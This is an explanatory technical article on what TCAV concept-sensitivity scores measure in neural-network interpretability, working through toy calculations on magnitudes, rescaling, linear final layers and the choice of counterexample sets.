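# How to read the size of a TCAV concept-sensitivity score

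## How a concept-sensitivity score is computed

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether a neural network's prediction responds to a concept that a person has chosen. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. Its running example is whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". TCAV gives a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer of the network. Many people read this score as the importance of the concept.

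An analyst who runs TCAV twice with the same model and the same concept may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the other, as *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes. Analysts usually take 0.7 to mean that the concept tends to favour the class, and 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect. There is no agreed scale for judging how far apart those two results are, or whether 0.7 is high. Any such scale would have to be based on what the score counts.

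### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list the previous layer produced. The new list is the layer's activation for that input, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one axis per number. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019) used eleven layers of the image classifier Inception v3, with activations of 81,920 to 352,800 numbers per image.

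The network outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. For example, an image classifier in the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, returns 1,001 logits for each picture. A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

TCAV uses a class's logit rather than its probability, and the two occasionally move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two classes, and a small change in the activation raises the zebra logit from 5 to 5.06 and the horse logit from 4 to 4.2. The probability of "zebra" falls from 0.73 to 0.70 even though its logit rises. Martin describes a positive result for an image as a rise in the class probability. This is convenient shorthand, but the formula guarantees a rise only in the logit.

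With the layers after a chosen layer held fixed, the zebra logit is a function of the activation at that layer. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. In a toy layer with only two numbers, a gradient of (1, 0) means the logit rises one for one with the first number and does not respond to small changes in the second. The gradient points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. This direction generally differs from image to image because the later layers are not linear, so drawing a conclusion about a whole class requires many images.

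### From two sets of examples to a direction

The analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it, such as pictures of striped things for "striped". The pictures need not come from the network's training data or match any of its labels. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept in one of their tests. The example in *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library Captum, uses 120. The analyst also needs a set of counterexamples, usually drawn at random from a large pool of images. A few of these may contain stripes, but Martin does not consider this critical.

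She then passes both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations, which form two groups of points. A linear classifier separates these groups with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. Kim and colleagues scale it to length 1.

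Several classifiers can do this. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, and logistic regression is the prominent alternative. The difference-of-means CAV, which Martin recommended after comparing methods, doesn't require fitting a boundary. This method subtracts the average counterexample activation from the average concept activation. In the two-number toy layer, suppose the concept examples average (5, 7) and the counterexamples average (2, 3). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

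The classifier's held-out accuracy, which is easy to confuse with the TCAV score, is the share of examples it sorts correctly among those it was not fitted on. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, distinguish this accuracy, which bears on whether the network encodes the concept at that layer, from the TCAV score, which bears on whether the prediction uses the concept. For example, a network could separate striped from unstriped pictures almost perfectly at some layer even though its zebra logit does not depend on the difference.

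### From the direction to the score

With the CAV in hand, the analyst turns to a third group of images, pictures of the class itself. For each zebra image *x* she computes the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the image's activation at the layer, h is the zebra logit as a function of that activation, ∇h is its gradient and v is the CAV. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV. Take an image whose gradient is (1, 0). A step of 0.1 along (0.6, 0.8) shifts the activation by (0.06, 0.08), the logit rises by about 0.06, and the rate is 0.6 per unit of distance.

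In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li explains the sign geometrically. The sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater.

The TCAV score is then a simple share:

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class images)

In one of Martin's tests, 146 of 150 zebra images had a positive sensitivity to stripes, so the score was about 0.97. Four invented zebra images and the CAV (0.6, 0.8) from above are enough to show the whole calculation.

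| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 | no |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.04 | yes |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Image 3, at 0.04, adds as much to the score as image 4, at 1.6. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and that one could use a measure that also accounts for their size. An obvious choice is the mean, which here is 0.51.

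That average has no fixed range, and it depends on the length of the CAV. If the analyst had used (3, 4) without dividing by 5, every sensitivity would be five times as large and the mean would be 2.55. The score would still be 0.75, because lengthening the CAV doesn't change the sign of any sensitivity.

Captum's source code returns the share of positive sensitivities and a "magnitude", which it computes as the mean sensitivity. But the explanatory text in the same file defines magnitude as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. For the four zebras, that ratio is 2.24 ÷ 2.44, or 0.92. An analyst who trusts the text will expect a number between 0 and 1 and may be puzzled to get 2.2.

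### Repeated runs

A run is one pass through these steps, with one counterexample set and one CAV. A different random counterexample set gives a different CAV, and possibly a different score. Suppose a second set in the toy example averages (6.75, 1) instead of (2, 3), a far bigger change than one would hope for in practice. The concept examples still average (5, 7), so the difference is now (−1.75, 6), and scaling it to length 1 gives a CAV of (−0.28, 0.96). The sensitivities for the same four zebras become −0.28, 0.76, −0.15 and 1.92. Only two of the four are positive, so the score drops to 0.5, even though the network and the zebra pictures haven't changed. The mean sensitivity rises slightly, from 0.51 to 0.56.

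Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs, each against a fresh batch of random examples, and look for scores that stay consistent. The repeated-run score, which some papers call Multi-TCAV, is the average of these scores. In the toy case it is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625.

The mean of a set of scores is their sum divided by how many there are. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The two toy scores each lie 0.125 from their mean of 0.625, so their variance is 0.0156. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.125, and is easier to read because it is in the same units as the score. When estimating from a sample, many programs divide by one less than the number of runs, which with only two runs raises the standard deviation to 0.18. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if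 the null hypothesis of no effect were true. Kim and colleagues obtain theirs from a t-test, which compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the scatter of the runs.

The number of runs varies widely. Kim and colleagues typically used 500. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports tests with 30 CAVs per concept, Li recommends at least 10 random sets, and the Captum tutorial uses four for its significance test.

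The tutorial prints its results for the first two of those sets, using 50 zebra images and three layers of GoogLeNet, another image classifier. All six scores for stripes are either 1.0 or 0.98, so at most one of the 50 images had a non-positive sensitivity in each case. At the layer inception4d, both scores are exactly 1.0, but the mean sensitivity is 2.20 with one random set and 1.08 with the other. The tutorial replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients, an average of gradients along a path from a blank input to the image, so its figures do not strictly follow the original formula. Scores do not always agree this closely. When Martin repeated the original procedure five times for several pairs of class and concept, with the same pool of concept images but different random images and training splits, the scores varied widely.

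### The usual reading of 0, 0.5 and 1

Wenkmann and Garreau give the common interpretation, that a score close to 1 means the concept shifts the classification towards the class, a score near 0.5 implies no consistent effect, and a low score indicates a strong negative effect. Schnoor and colleagues similarly describe these scores as predominantly positive, neutral and negative influence. Li reads a score of 0.8 for stripes as meaning that stripes positively influence 80% of the zebra predictions. Li's reading is the closest to the formula, although "influence" here still refers to the sign of a slope at one point. The formula doesn't support Wenkmann and Garreau's word "strong", since a class in which every sensitivity is −0.001 also scores 0.

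The score counts only sensitivities above zero, so an image with a sensitivity of exactly zero is treated the same as one with a negative sensitivity. As Schnoor and colleagues note, a concept to which the logit does not respond at all gets a score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit for every image. On the usual reading, a concept with neutral influence should score 0.5.

Not everyone applies the usual reading consistently. Martin tested a "banded" concept on zebras, found a score of 0 at one layer, and concluded that banding was minimally predictive for the class. On the usual reading, that score means banding counts against "zebra". Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and took a low score for a concept with no diagnostic value as a sign that TCAV works. Both treat the score as a measure of importance, with 0 meaning none. But the significance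 test in Kim and colleagues' paper puts "no effect" at 0.5, and the documentation for PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* treats a score far from 0.5 in either direction as a sign that the concept is relevant.

A score of 0.95 means much the same on both scales, but scores of 0.05 and 0.5 do not. On the importance scale, 0.05 indicates an unimportant concept and 0.5 a moderately important one. On the signed scale, a score near 1 means the concept favours the class, a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means it opposes the class. The signed scale fits the formula better and appears in most of the recent literature, so it is the interpretation to test.

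## Frequency of influence versus strength of influence

If stripes get a score of 0.9 for the class "zebra", the 0.9 is by definition a share of images. People also read such a number as the strength of an effect, as a probability, or as a point on a scale where 0.9 is one and a half times as important as 0.6, but those readings don't follow from the definition.

### Four readings of 0.9

A score of 0.9 means that for 90% of the zebra images tested, the zebra logit would rise if the activation at the chosen layer moved a very short distance along the chosen CAV. The number of inputs limits the possible scores. Captum's tutorial on film-review sentiment computes each score from three short sentences, so each score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

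Captum's tutorial *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* treats the score as a strength, so that a higher score means a more important concept. It plots the shares for stripes and concludes that the zebra images are "very sensitive" to stripes. The plot can't support this, because a class in which every sensitivity is 0.0001 also scores 1. Share and strength can even move in opposite directions. In the tutorial's own figures for the layer inception4c, the share falls from 1 to 0.98 when the second random set replaces the first, while the mean sensitivity rises from 1.75 to 1.97. Kim and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion in the original paper by presenting the score as a measure of "relative importance".

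A score of 0.9 is a probability only in the sense that a tested zebra image picked at random has a 0.9 chance of having a positive sensitivity to stripes. It doesn't estimate the chance that the network uses stripes, or the chance that a new set of counterexamples would give the same answer.

A TCAV score of 0.9 is 1.5 times a score of 0.6 only as a count of images with positive sensitivity, so the ratio doesn't show how much more strongly one concept affects the logit than another. Suppose we score two concepts on ten zebra images. For stripes, nine sensitivities are 0.01 and one is −5, so the score is 0.9 and the mean sensitivity is −0.49. For grass, six are 3 and four are −0.1, so the score is 0.6 and the mean is 1.76. Grass has the lower score, but its average effect on the logit is positive and larger in size than that of stripes.

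Second, a ratio of two scores is meaningful only if zero means "none". On the signed scale, a score of 0.5 means "no consistent effect". Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are 0.4 and 0.1 above that point, so by this measure the first concept is four times as influential as the second. Measured from 0, the ratio is 1.5.

### One large gradient

The four zebra images from the earlier example, with the CAV (0.6, 0.8), had sensitivities of 0.6, −0.2, 0.04 and 1.6. The score was 0.75 and the mean sensitivity was 0.51.

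Multiplying the gradient of image 4 by 100, from (0, 2) to (0, 200), raises its sensitivity to 160. Three of the four sensitivities are still positive, so the score stays at 0.75, but the mean rises to 40.11. If the gradient of image 2 is multiplied by 100 instead, its sensitivity goes from −0.2 to −20 and the mean falls to −4.44, but the score is still 0.75. An analyst who sees only the score can't tell whether the concept steeply raises the zebra logit in one image or steeply lowers it in another.

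The count can also exaggerate a small change when a sensitivity is near zero. If image 3's gradient were (0.2, −0.2) instead of (0.2, −0.1), its sensitivity would be −0.04 instead of 0.04. The score would drop from 0.75 to 0.5, which is usually read as a change from "favours the class" to "no consistent effect", while the mean would drop only from 0.51 to 0.49.

One extreme image can determine the mean, as image 4 does above, but it can change a count by at most one.

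### Measures that keep the magnitude

Kim and colleagues' remark that one could also use the size of the sensitivities left open how. Later work has gone several ways.

In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) use a "magnitude TCAV score", which is the mean sensitivity over the images that the network predicts as the class. Kim and colleagues select images by their label instead. If the toy network mistook image 2 for a horse, Brown and Kvinge would leave it out and get 0.75 instead of 0.51.

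They wanted to show that an attacker can manipulate concept-based explanations by slightly altering the concept pictures. They computed the magnitude score with clean pictures and again with altered ones, against 70 sets of 50 random images. In one test, they altered the pictures for "scaly" and looked at several snake classes. For "green snake", the score fell only marginally at layer mixed3b but a great deal at layer mixed4a. A sign count would not reveal such a fall if the sensitivities shrank without crossing zero.

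*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) pairs restaurant reviews with versions that people edited to change one aspect, such as food quality. The paper compares the effect that an explanation method predicts for a single review with the actual change in the model's output. This comparison also requires a magnitude, which a share of reviews doesn't provide, so the paper keeps the raw sensitivity of each review, one number per output class.

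The raw sensitivity is computed on logits, though, while the actual change is a difference between two probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1. Abraham and colleagues therefore passed each sensitivity through the function tanh, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards −1 or 1. The four toy sensitivities become 0.54, −0.20, 0.04 and 0.92, and a sensitivity of 160 becomes 1. The results are in the right range, but they still aren't changes in probability, because how far a probability moves also depends on the other classes' logits and the size of the step.

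Captum computes "magnitude" as the mean sensitivity, although its explanatory text describes it as the positive portion of the total. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the library's reference page, repeats that description and gives sample magnitudes of 0.6613 and 0.3387 for two concepts, which add up to 1, as portions should. The magnitudes in the image tutorial are 1.7528 and −1.7528, which add up to 0 because, with two concepts, the second CAV is the first reversed. An analyst can tell which formula her version uses by adding the two magnitudes.

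The documented formula would have been a reasonable measure. It reflects the relative sizes of the sensitivities within a class and always lies between 0 and 1. But it can't measure the overall strength of the effect, since a class in which every sensitivity is 0.0001 also gets a 1.

### What rescaling does to each measure

The mean sensitivity is in logits per unit of distance in the activation space, and neither unit is fixed. The table shows how several changes affect the toy example. The tanh column averages the four squeezed values so that it can be compared with the other columns. Abraham and colleagues did not take this average.

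| Change | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity | Mean after tanh | Positive portion of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Gradient of image 4 × 100 | 0.75 | 40.11 | 0.34 | 0.999 |
| Gradient of image 2 × 100 | 0.75 | −4.44 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| All logits × 2 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| CAV length × 5 | 0.75 | 2.55 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Activations × 10, CAV length kept at 1 | 0.75 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
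| Second activation number subtracted from every logit | 0.25 | −0.29 | −0.23 | 0.29 |

Doubling all the logits doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but it makes the network more confident. With logits of 5 and 4, the probability of "zebra" is 0.73; with 10 and 8, it is 0.88. Two networks that make the same classifications can therefore have very different mean sensitivities because one is more confident.

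The CAV's length affects the mean sensitivity unless the software sets it to 1. Captum uses the classifier's weights without rescaling them. In the image tutorial, the mean sensitivity at inception4d halves with a new random set. The new CAV may point in a direction to which the class score is less sensitive, or it may just be shorter, and the printed output doesn't show which. Setting every CAV to length 1, as Kim and colleagues do, removes this ambiguity.

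When tanh is applied to each sensitivity before averaging, the length of the CAV determines how much the result reflects frequency or strength. A very short CAV gives tiny sensitivities, which tanh hardly changes, so the average behaves like the mean of the raw sensitivities. A very long CAV pushes every value close to −1 or 1, so the average depends almost entirely on how many sensitivities are positive and how many are negative. In the toy example, it approaches 0.5 because three images are near 1 and one is near −1. The smooth scores proposed more recently also require choosing a balance between frequency and strength.

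The activations have no natural unit either. Suppose an engineer multiplies every activation at the layer by 10 and divides the next layer's incoming weights by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but a step of length 1 now covers a tenth of the distance in the old units, so every gradient is a tenth of its former size. The effect on the mean depends on how the analyst builds the CAV. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there is one concept picture at (5, 7) and one counterexample at (2, 3).

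| CAV | Mean sensitivity before | After activations × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled to length 1 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| Raw difference of means | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Raw weights of a support vector machine | 0.204 | 0.00204 |

All three CAVs point in the same direction. The support vector machine sets its weights so that the nearest example on each side gets a value of 1 or −1. With two points 5 apart, the weights have length 2/5, and with points 50 apart, they are a tenth as long. Moving the concept and counterexample groups farther apart therefore shortens the raw weights of a support vector machine, while it lengthens a raw difference of means.

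Of the three, only the raw difference of means survives the change. Its sensitivity is also the easiest to explain. It estimates how much the logit would change from the average counterexample to the average concept example if the slope stayed constant. In a deep network the slope usually varies, so the estimate is rough.

If the engineer rescales only some of the numbers in the activation, even the sign of a sensitivity can change. Suppose she multiplies just the first number by 10 and compensates in the next layer. A classifier that draws the equivalent boundary now has weights proportional to (0.06, 0.8), and the gradient of image 2 becomes (−0.1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.394, whereas the sensitivity was −0.2 before. A difference-of-means CAV doesn't have this problem, because its first entry is multiplied by 10 while the gradient's first entry is divided by 10. *E-TCAV* gives this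 invariance to feature scaling as one reason for using difference-of-means CAVs.

The last row of the first table shows the effect of subtracting the second number in the activation from every class's logit. The probabilities stay the same for every possible image, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But every gradient loses (0, 1), so the four sensitivities become −0.2, −1, −0.76 and 0.8, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.25. A training loss computed only from the probabilities is the same for both versions of the network. An analyst could avoid the problem by differentiating the logarithm of the class probability instead of the logit.

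Mean sensitivities are therefore safest to compare within one layer of one network, for one class, with all CAVs at length 1. Comparisons across layers are weak. In Brown and Kvinge's layer-by-layer plots of magnitude scores, the gap between clean and altered pictures at a given layer is informative, but a curve may be higher at one layer than at another only because the layers' activations differ in size.

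### Layers with only a linear map after them

Counting signs avoids most of these unit problems, but at some layers every input has the same sign. *E-TCAV* proves that the sensitivity is the same for every input if the map from the layer to the logits is linear, with or without an added constant.

The proof is short. Write the class logit as a function of the activation *a*:

h(a) = w · a + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient of this function is w, whatever the value of *a*. The sensitivity of any image *x* is therefore

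S(x) = w · v

and *x* does not appear on the right-hand side. If w · v is positive, every image has a positive sensitivity and the score is 1. Otherwise no image has one, and the score is 0. A single run can give no other value.

In the toy layer with w = (0.2, −0.1), the CAV (0.6, 0.8) gives a sensitivity w · v of 0.04 and a score of 1. Changing w to (0, 2) raises the sensitivity to 1.6, forty times as large, but the score is still 1. With the original w, the CAV from the second counterexample set in the earlier example, (−0.28, 0.96), gives a sensitivity of −0.152 and a score of 0.

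The class images no longer affect the score, so replacing the zebras with horses, or with pure noise, would give the same score for "zebra". *E-TCAV* uses this to save computation, replacing a pass through the network for every image with one multiplication of w by v. A score of 1 at such a layer is therefore a single yes-or-no result, even if the software presents it as a share of 150 images.

The penultimate layer meets the condition by definition. In the image classifiers ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, this is the average-pooling layer, which averages the activation over all positions in the image. Some of these networks also have a dropout step, which randomly switches off parts of the activation during training but does nothing afterwards, so the theorem still holds. The language model RoBERTa has a nonlinear step in its standard classification head, so *E-TCAV* takes the activation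 from inside the head, after that step.

At these layers, the analyst can recover some of the lost information by reporting the cosine of the angle between w and v, which is w · v divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the scale of the logits or the length of the CAV. For w = (0.2, −0.1) and the first CAV, it is 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees, so the score is 1 even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular. For w = (0, 2), the cosine is 0.8.

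### The necktie table

One of *E-TCAV*'s experiments shows how misleading an average of such scores can be. It uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and networks trained to decide whether a person's hair is blond. About 99.35% of the blond people wear no necktie, so a network could learn to treat a tie as evidence against blond hair. The experiment contrasts pictures with and without a tie and computes scores for the class "not blond". These scores should be high. Each entry below is the mean and standard deviation over 30 CAVs from support vector machines. The last column is calculated from the others.

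| Network and layer | Mean ± standard deviation | The 30 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, Mixed_7c | 0.533 ± 0.507 | 16 ones, 14 zeros |
| ResNet-50, layer4.2 | 0.967 ± 0.183 | 29 ones, 1 zero |
| DenseNet-121, denselayer16 | 0.452 ± 0.340 | some between 0 and 1 |
| Average pooling, all three networks | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 30 ones |

Mixed_7c is the last block of Inception before average pooling. Average pooling and the final layer are both linear, so the theorem also covers Mixed_7c, and each of its 30 scores must be 0 or 1. Their mean of 0.533 comes from 16 scores of 1 and 14 of 0.

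The standard deviation confirms, without the theorem, that every score is 0 or 1. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, and equals it only at 0 and 1. The variance of a set of scores with mean m therefore can't exceed m − m², and reaches that limit only if every score is 0 or 1. For m = 0.533 the limit is 0.249. Dividing by 29 instead of 30 raises it to 0.257, and the square root is 0.507, which matches the reported standard deviation. For denselayer16 the largest possible standard deviation would be 0.506, and the reported 0.340 is well below it. DenseNet has a nonlinear step after that layer, so the scores there can take intermediate values.

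The mean score of 0.533 comes from 30 runs that each scored exactly 0 or 1. In 16 runs, moving along the necktie CAV raised the "not blond" logit for every image, and in the other 14 it raised the logit for none. The mean therefore measures how well the runs agree on the sign of one product, w · v. It would usually be read as showing that neckties have no consistent effect on "not blond", but no single run showed that. If every run at a layer scored about 0.533, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be close to zero and the tie direction would raise the logit for roughly half the images. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if only the mean is published. The same caution applies to a melanoma study, discussed later with the tests against known answers, in which scores also come out at exactly 0 or 1.

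The disagreement at Mixed_7c comes from the CAVs, since w is fixed. With difference-of-means CAVs, *E-TCAV* reports 1.000 ± 0.000 at the same layer. That stability is partly algebraic. Pooling is an average, so averaging the difference of means at Mixed_7c over the positions in the picture gives the difference of means at the pooling layer. Given the same examples, the two layers must produce the same sensitivity, up to the scaling of the CAV, and so the same score.

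This bears on one of *E-TCAV*'s main claims, that layers near the end of a network agree with the penultimate layer. *E-TCAV* measures agreement for each concept as 1 minus the gap between the two layers' scores, then averages over concepts. With difference-of-means CAVs, Mixed_7c and ResNet's layer4.2 both reach 1.000 on three of the four image datasets, and 0.963 and 0.955 respectively on the fourth. For those two layers, the algebra predicts near-perfect agreement whatever the network's weights, so the agreement is no evidence that the network represents neckties, or any other concept, in the same way at both depths.

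## How the counterexample set shapes the score

A CAV points from one group of pictures to another, so its direction depends on both. The label "stripes" describes only the concept set, so readers also need to know what the striped pictures were compared with to interpret the score. Two analysts using the same network, layer and striped pictures can get opposite scores if they choose different counterexamples.

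The arithmetic below uses difference-of-means CAVs because the role of the counterexamples is easiest to see there, as their average is subtracted. A fitted classifier also depends on the counterexamples, but less transparently, and it can give a different direction for the same two sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) includes a test where the true concept direction is known. The pattern-based CAV, which for two groups is the difference of means, lines up with that direction, while the classifier's CAV clearly diverges from it.

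### Opposite scores from one model and one concept set

In this example, a layer outputs two numbers, which average (3, 1) for striped pictures. One analyst contrasts these pictures with random photos, which average (0, 0). Another contrasts them with pictures of other textures, such as dots and mesh, which average (4, 0). Only a linear map follows the layer, so the zebra logit has the same gradient, (1, −0.5), for every image.

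| Counterexamples | CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photos | (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1) | 3 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 2.5 | 1 |
| Other textures | (3, 1) − (4, 0) = (−1, 1) | −1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −1.5 | 0 |

On the usual reading, the first analyst concludes that stripes favour "zebra" in every image, and the second that they oppose it in every image. With a linear map and an unscaled difference-of-means CAV, the sensitivity equals the average zebra logit of the concept pictures minus that of the counterexamples. Apart from a constant, the average logit is 2.5 for striped pictures, 0 for random photos and 4 for other textures. These averages would be unusual for a zebra detector, but both scores describe the model correctly.

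The first CAV is also the sum of two others: (3, 1) = (4, 0) + (−1, 1). The step from random photos to stripes is the step from random photos to other textures, plus the step from other textures to stripes. The sensitivities add up in the same way, 2.5 = 4 − 1.5, so the positive result against random photos comes entirely from what striped pictures share with other textures.

A real pool of photos will include some textures. If a share q of the counterexamples are other textures and the rest are random photos, the sensitivity is 2.5 − 4q, so the score is 1 when q is below 0.625 and 0 otherwise. The comparison of pooled and species-balanced counterexamples on bird photographs, discussed later with the adjusted scores, also concerns the pool's make-up.

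If the later layers are not linear, the change can be harder to notice. The four zebra images from the first example have gradients of (1, 0), (−1, 0.5), (0.2, −0.1) and (0, 2). Their sensitivities are 3, −2.5, 0.5 and 2 against random photos, and −1, 1.5, −0.3 and 2 against other textures. Three of the four sensitivities change sign, but the score falls only from 0.75 to 0.5 because two go from positive to negative and one goes from negative to positive.

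Repeated runs don't remove the score's dependence on the counterexample pool. Using fresh batches from one pool averages out random variation between batches, but the average CAV still points away from that pool's mean. In the linear example, the repeated-run score approaches 1 with large batches of random photos and 0 with large batches of other textures.

### When the random pool contains the concept

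Wenkmann and Garreau draw their random examples uniformly from the training set, so some of them may show the concept. In one of their tests, the data is a table about people and the concept is "sex = Female", so a uniform draw will include women.

Let π be the share of the pool that shows the concept, μ_C the average activation of the concept set, and μ_N the average activation of the pool members without the concept. Assume that the pool members with the concept also average μ_C. The pool as a whole then averages πμ_C + (1 − π)μ_N, and the CAV is

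μ_C − [πμ_C + (1 − π)μ_N] = (1 − π)(μ_C − μ_N)

This is the CAV from a clean pool multiplied by 1 − π. Its direction is the same, so with unlimited data every sensitivity would keep its sign and the score wouldn't change. This supports Martin's view that a few striped pictures among the counterexamples are not critical.

With limited data, the shortening matters because the noise doesn't shrink along with the signal. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the mean and the covariance of a difference-of-means CAV. The covariance describes how much the entries of the CAV vary from one sample to the next, and how they vary together. It equals

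Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of counterexamples and concept examples, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the spread of activations within each group. Contamination pulls the two means together but leaves most of this spread in place. It even adds a little along the line between the means.

Suppose the sensitivity to stripes in the linear example follows a bell curve across runs, with a standard deviation of 2. Each run scores 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expected repeated-run score is the probability that a run's sensitivity is positive.

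| Share of striped pictures in the pool | Average CAV | Average sensitivity | Expected repeated-run score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | (2.4, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The model is the same in every row, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.89 comes from the counterexample pool, not from a weaker influence of the concept. An analyst could get back to 0.89 by removing the striped pictures from the pool, or by using about 1/(1 − π)² times as many concept examples and counterexamples, which is four times as many when half the pool is striped (π = 0.5).

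FastCAV, a recent variant, introduces this kind of contamination on purpose by subtracting the average of all the pictures, including the concept set, from the concept average. Schnoor and colleagues show that when the groups are the same size, the result is exactly half the difference-of-means CAV. Here the shorter vector is no noisier relative to its length, because the same concept pictures enter both averages and the noise halves too.

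The assumption behind the derivation often fails in practice. For example, a concept set may consist of close-ups of striped cloth, while the striped things in the pool are distant awnings and shirts. If the average of the pool's striped pictures lies a fraction t of the way from μ_N to μ_C, the CAV keeps its direction and its length is multiplied by 1 − πt. If the average lies off that line, the CAV changes direction. For instance, if a fifth of the pool is striped and those pictures average (1, 2) instead of (3, 1), the CAV becomes (2.8, 0.6), about 6 degrees away from (3, 1).

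*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which each picture contains four coloured shapes. For the concept "red", all four shapes in each concept picture are red, and the counterexamples are random pictures from the dataset. The simple version has three equally common colours. If the shapes get their colours independently, about 80% of the counterexamples are contaminated with at least one red shape. But only a third of the shapes in the counterexamples are red, so at a layer that averages over shapes, a difference-of-means CAV would have the same direction as one computed from counterexamples with no red, and two thirds of its length.

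Nicolson and colleagues observed that the CAVs for red, blue and green tend to point away from each other, so that the red CAV also represents "not blue" and "not green". They attribute this to how the network encodes colours that can't occur together, but contrasting each colour with the same pool of counterexamples could by itself produce much of the effect. At a layer that averages over shapes, each colour's CAV is that colour's average minus an equal mix of all three, so the three CAVs add up to zero. Three vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of −0.5, whatever directions the network uses for the colours.

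With six colours the same argument gives −0.2, and the negative similarities were indeed weaker in the six-colour version of Elements. The argument applies only approximately, because the CAVs in the experiment came from fitted classifiers. Still, negative similarities of this size are weak evidence about the network until someone rules out the pool as their source.

### Four choices of counterexamples

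Random photos are the default, and there are three main alternatives.

| Counterexamples | What a positive sensitivity to stripes means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random photos | The logit rises in the direction from the average photo to the striped pictures | Striped pictures differ from the average photo in more than their stripes |
| Contrasting concepts, such as dots and mesh | The logit rises in the direction from other textures to stripes | Any effect that all the textures share drops out |
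| Matched pictures without stripes | The logit rises when stripes appear and little else changes | Matched pairs are scarce, and editing can leave traces of its own |
| Photos from another dataset | The logit rises in the direction from that dataset's average to the striped pictures | Every difference between the two collections enters the CAV |

### Contrasting concepts

Kim and colleagues also proposed the "relative CAV", for which the analyst trains the classifier on two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair. The resulting direction measures whether an image is closer to one or the other. With three textures, the analyst contrasts striped pictures with a combined set of dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras. A high score there means that moving towards stripes and away from the other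 textures tends to raise the zebra logit, which is a narrower claim than "stripes matter for zebras".

Relative scores depend on each other. The CAV for dots against stripes is the CAV for stripes against dots reversed, so if stripes score 0.9, dots score 0.1, apart from images with a sensitivity of exactly zero. Dots would still score 0.1 if they raised the zebra logit steeply and stripes raised it slightly more. With three textures in sets of equal size, the three difference-of-means CAVs add up to zero, and so do the three sensitivities of any image. At most two of those sensitivities can be positive, so the three scores can't add up to more than 2, even if the network's zebra logit rises with every texture.

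This may explain why Kim and colleagues were satisfied with a low score for a concept with no diagnostic value for diabetic eye disease. They say they also used relative CAVs for the diagnostic concepts of this disease. If the counterexamples showed the other diagnostic concepts, a low score means this concept raises the logit less than those do. A concept with no effect would then get a low score as long as the others had a positive effect.

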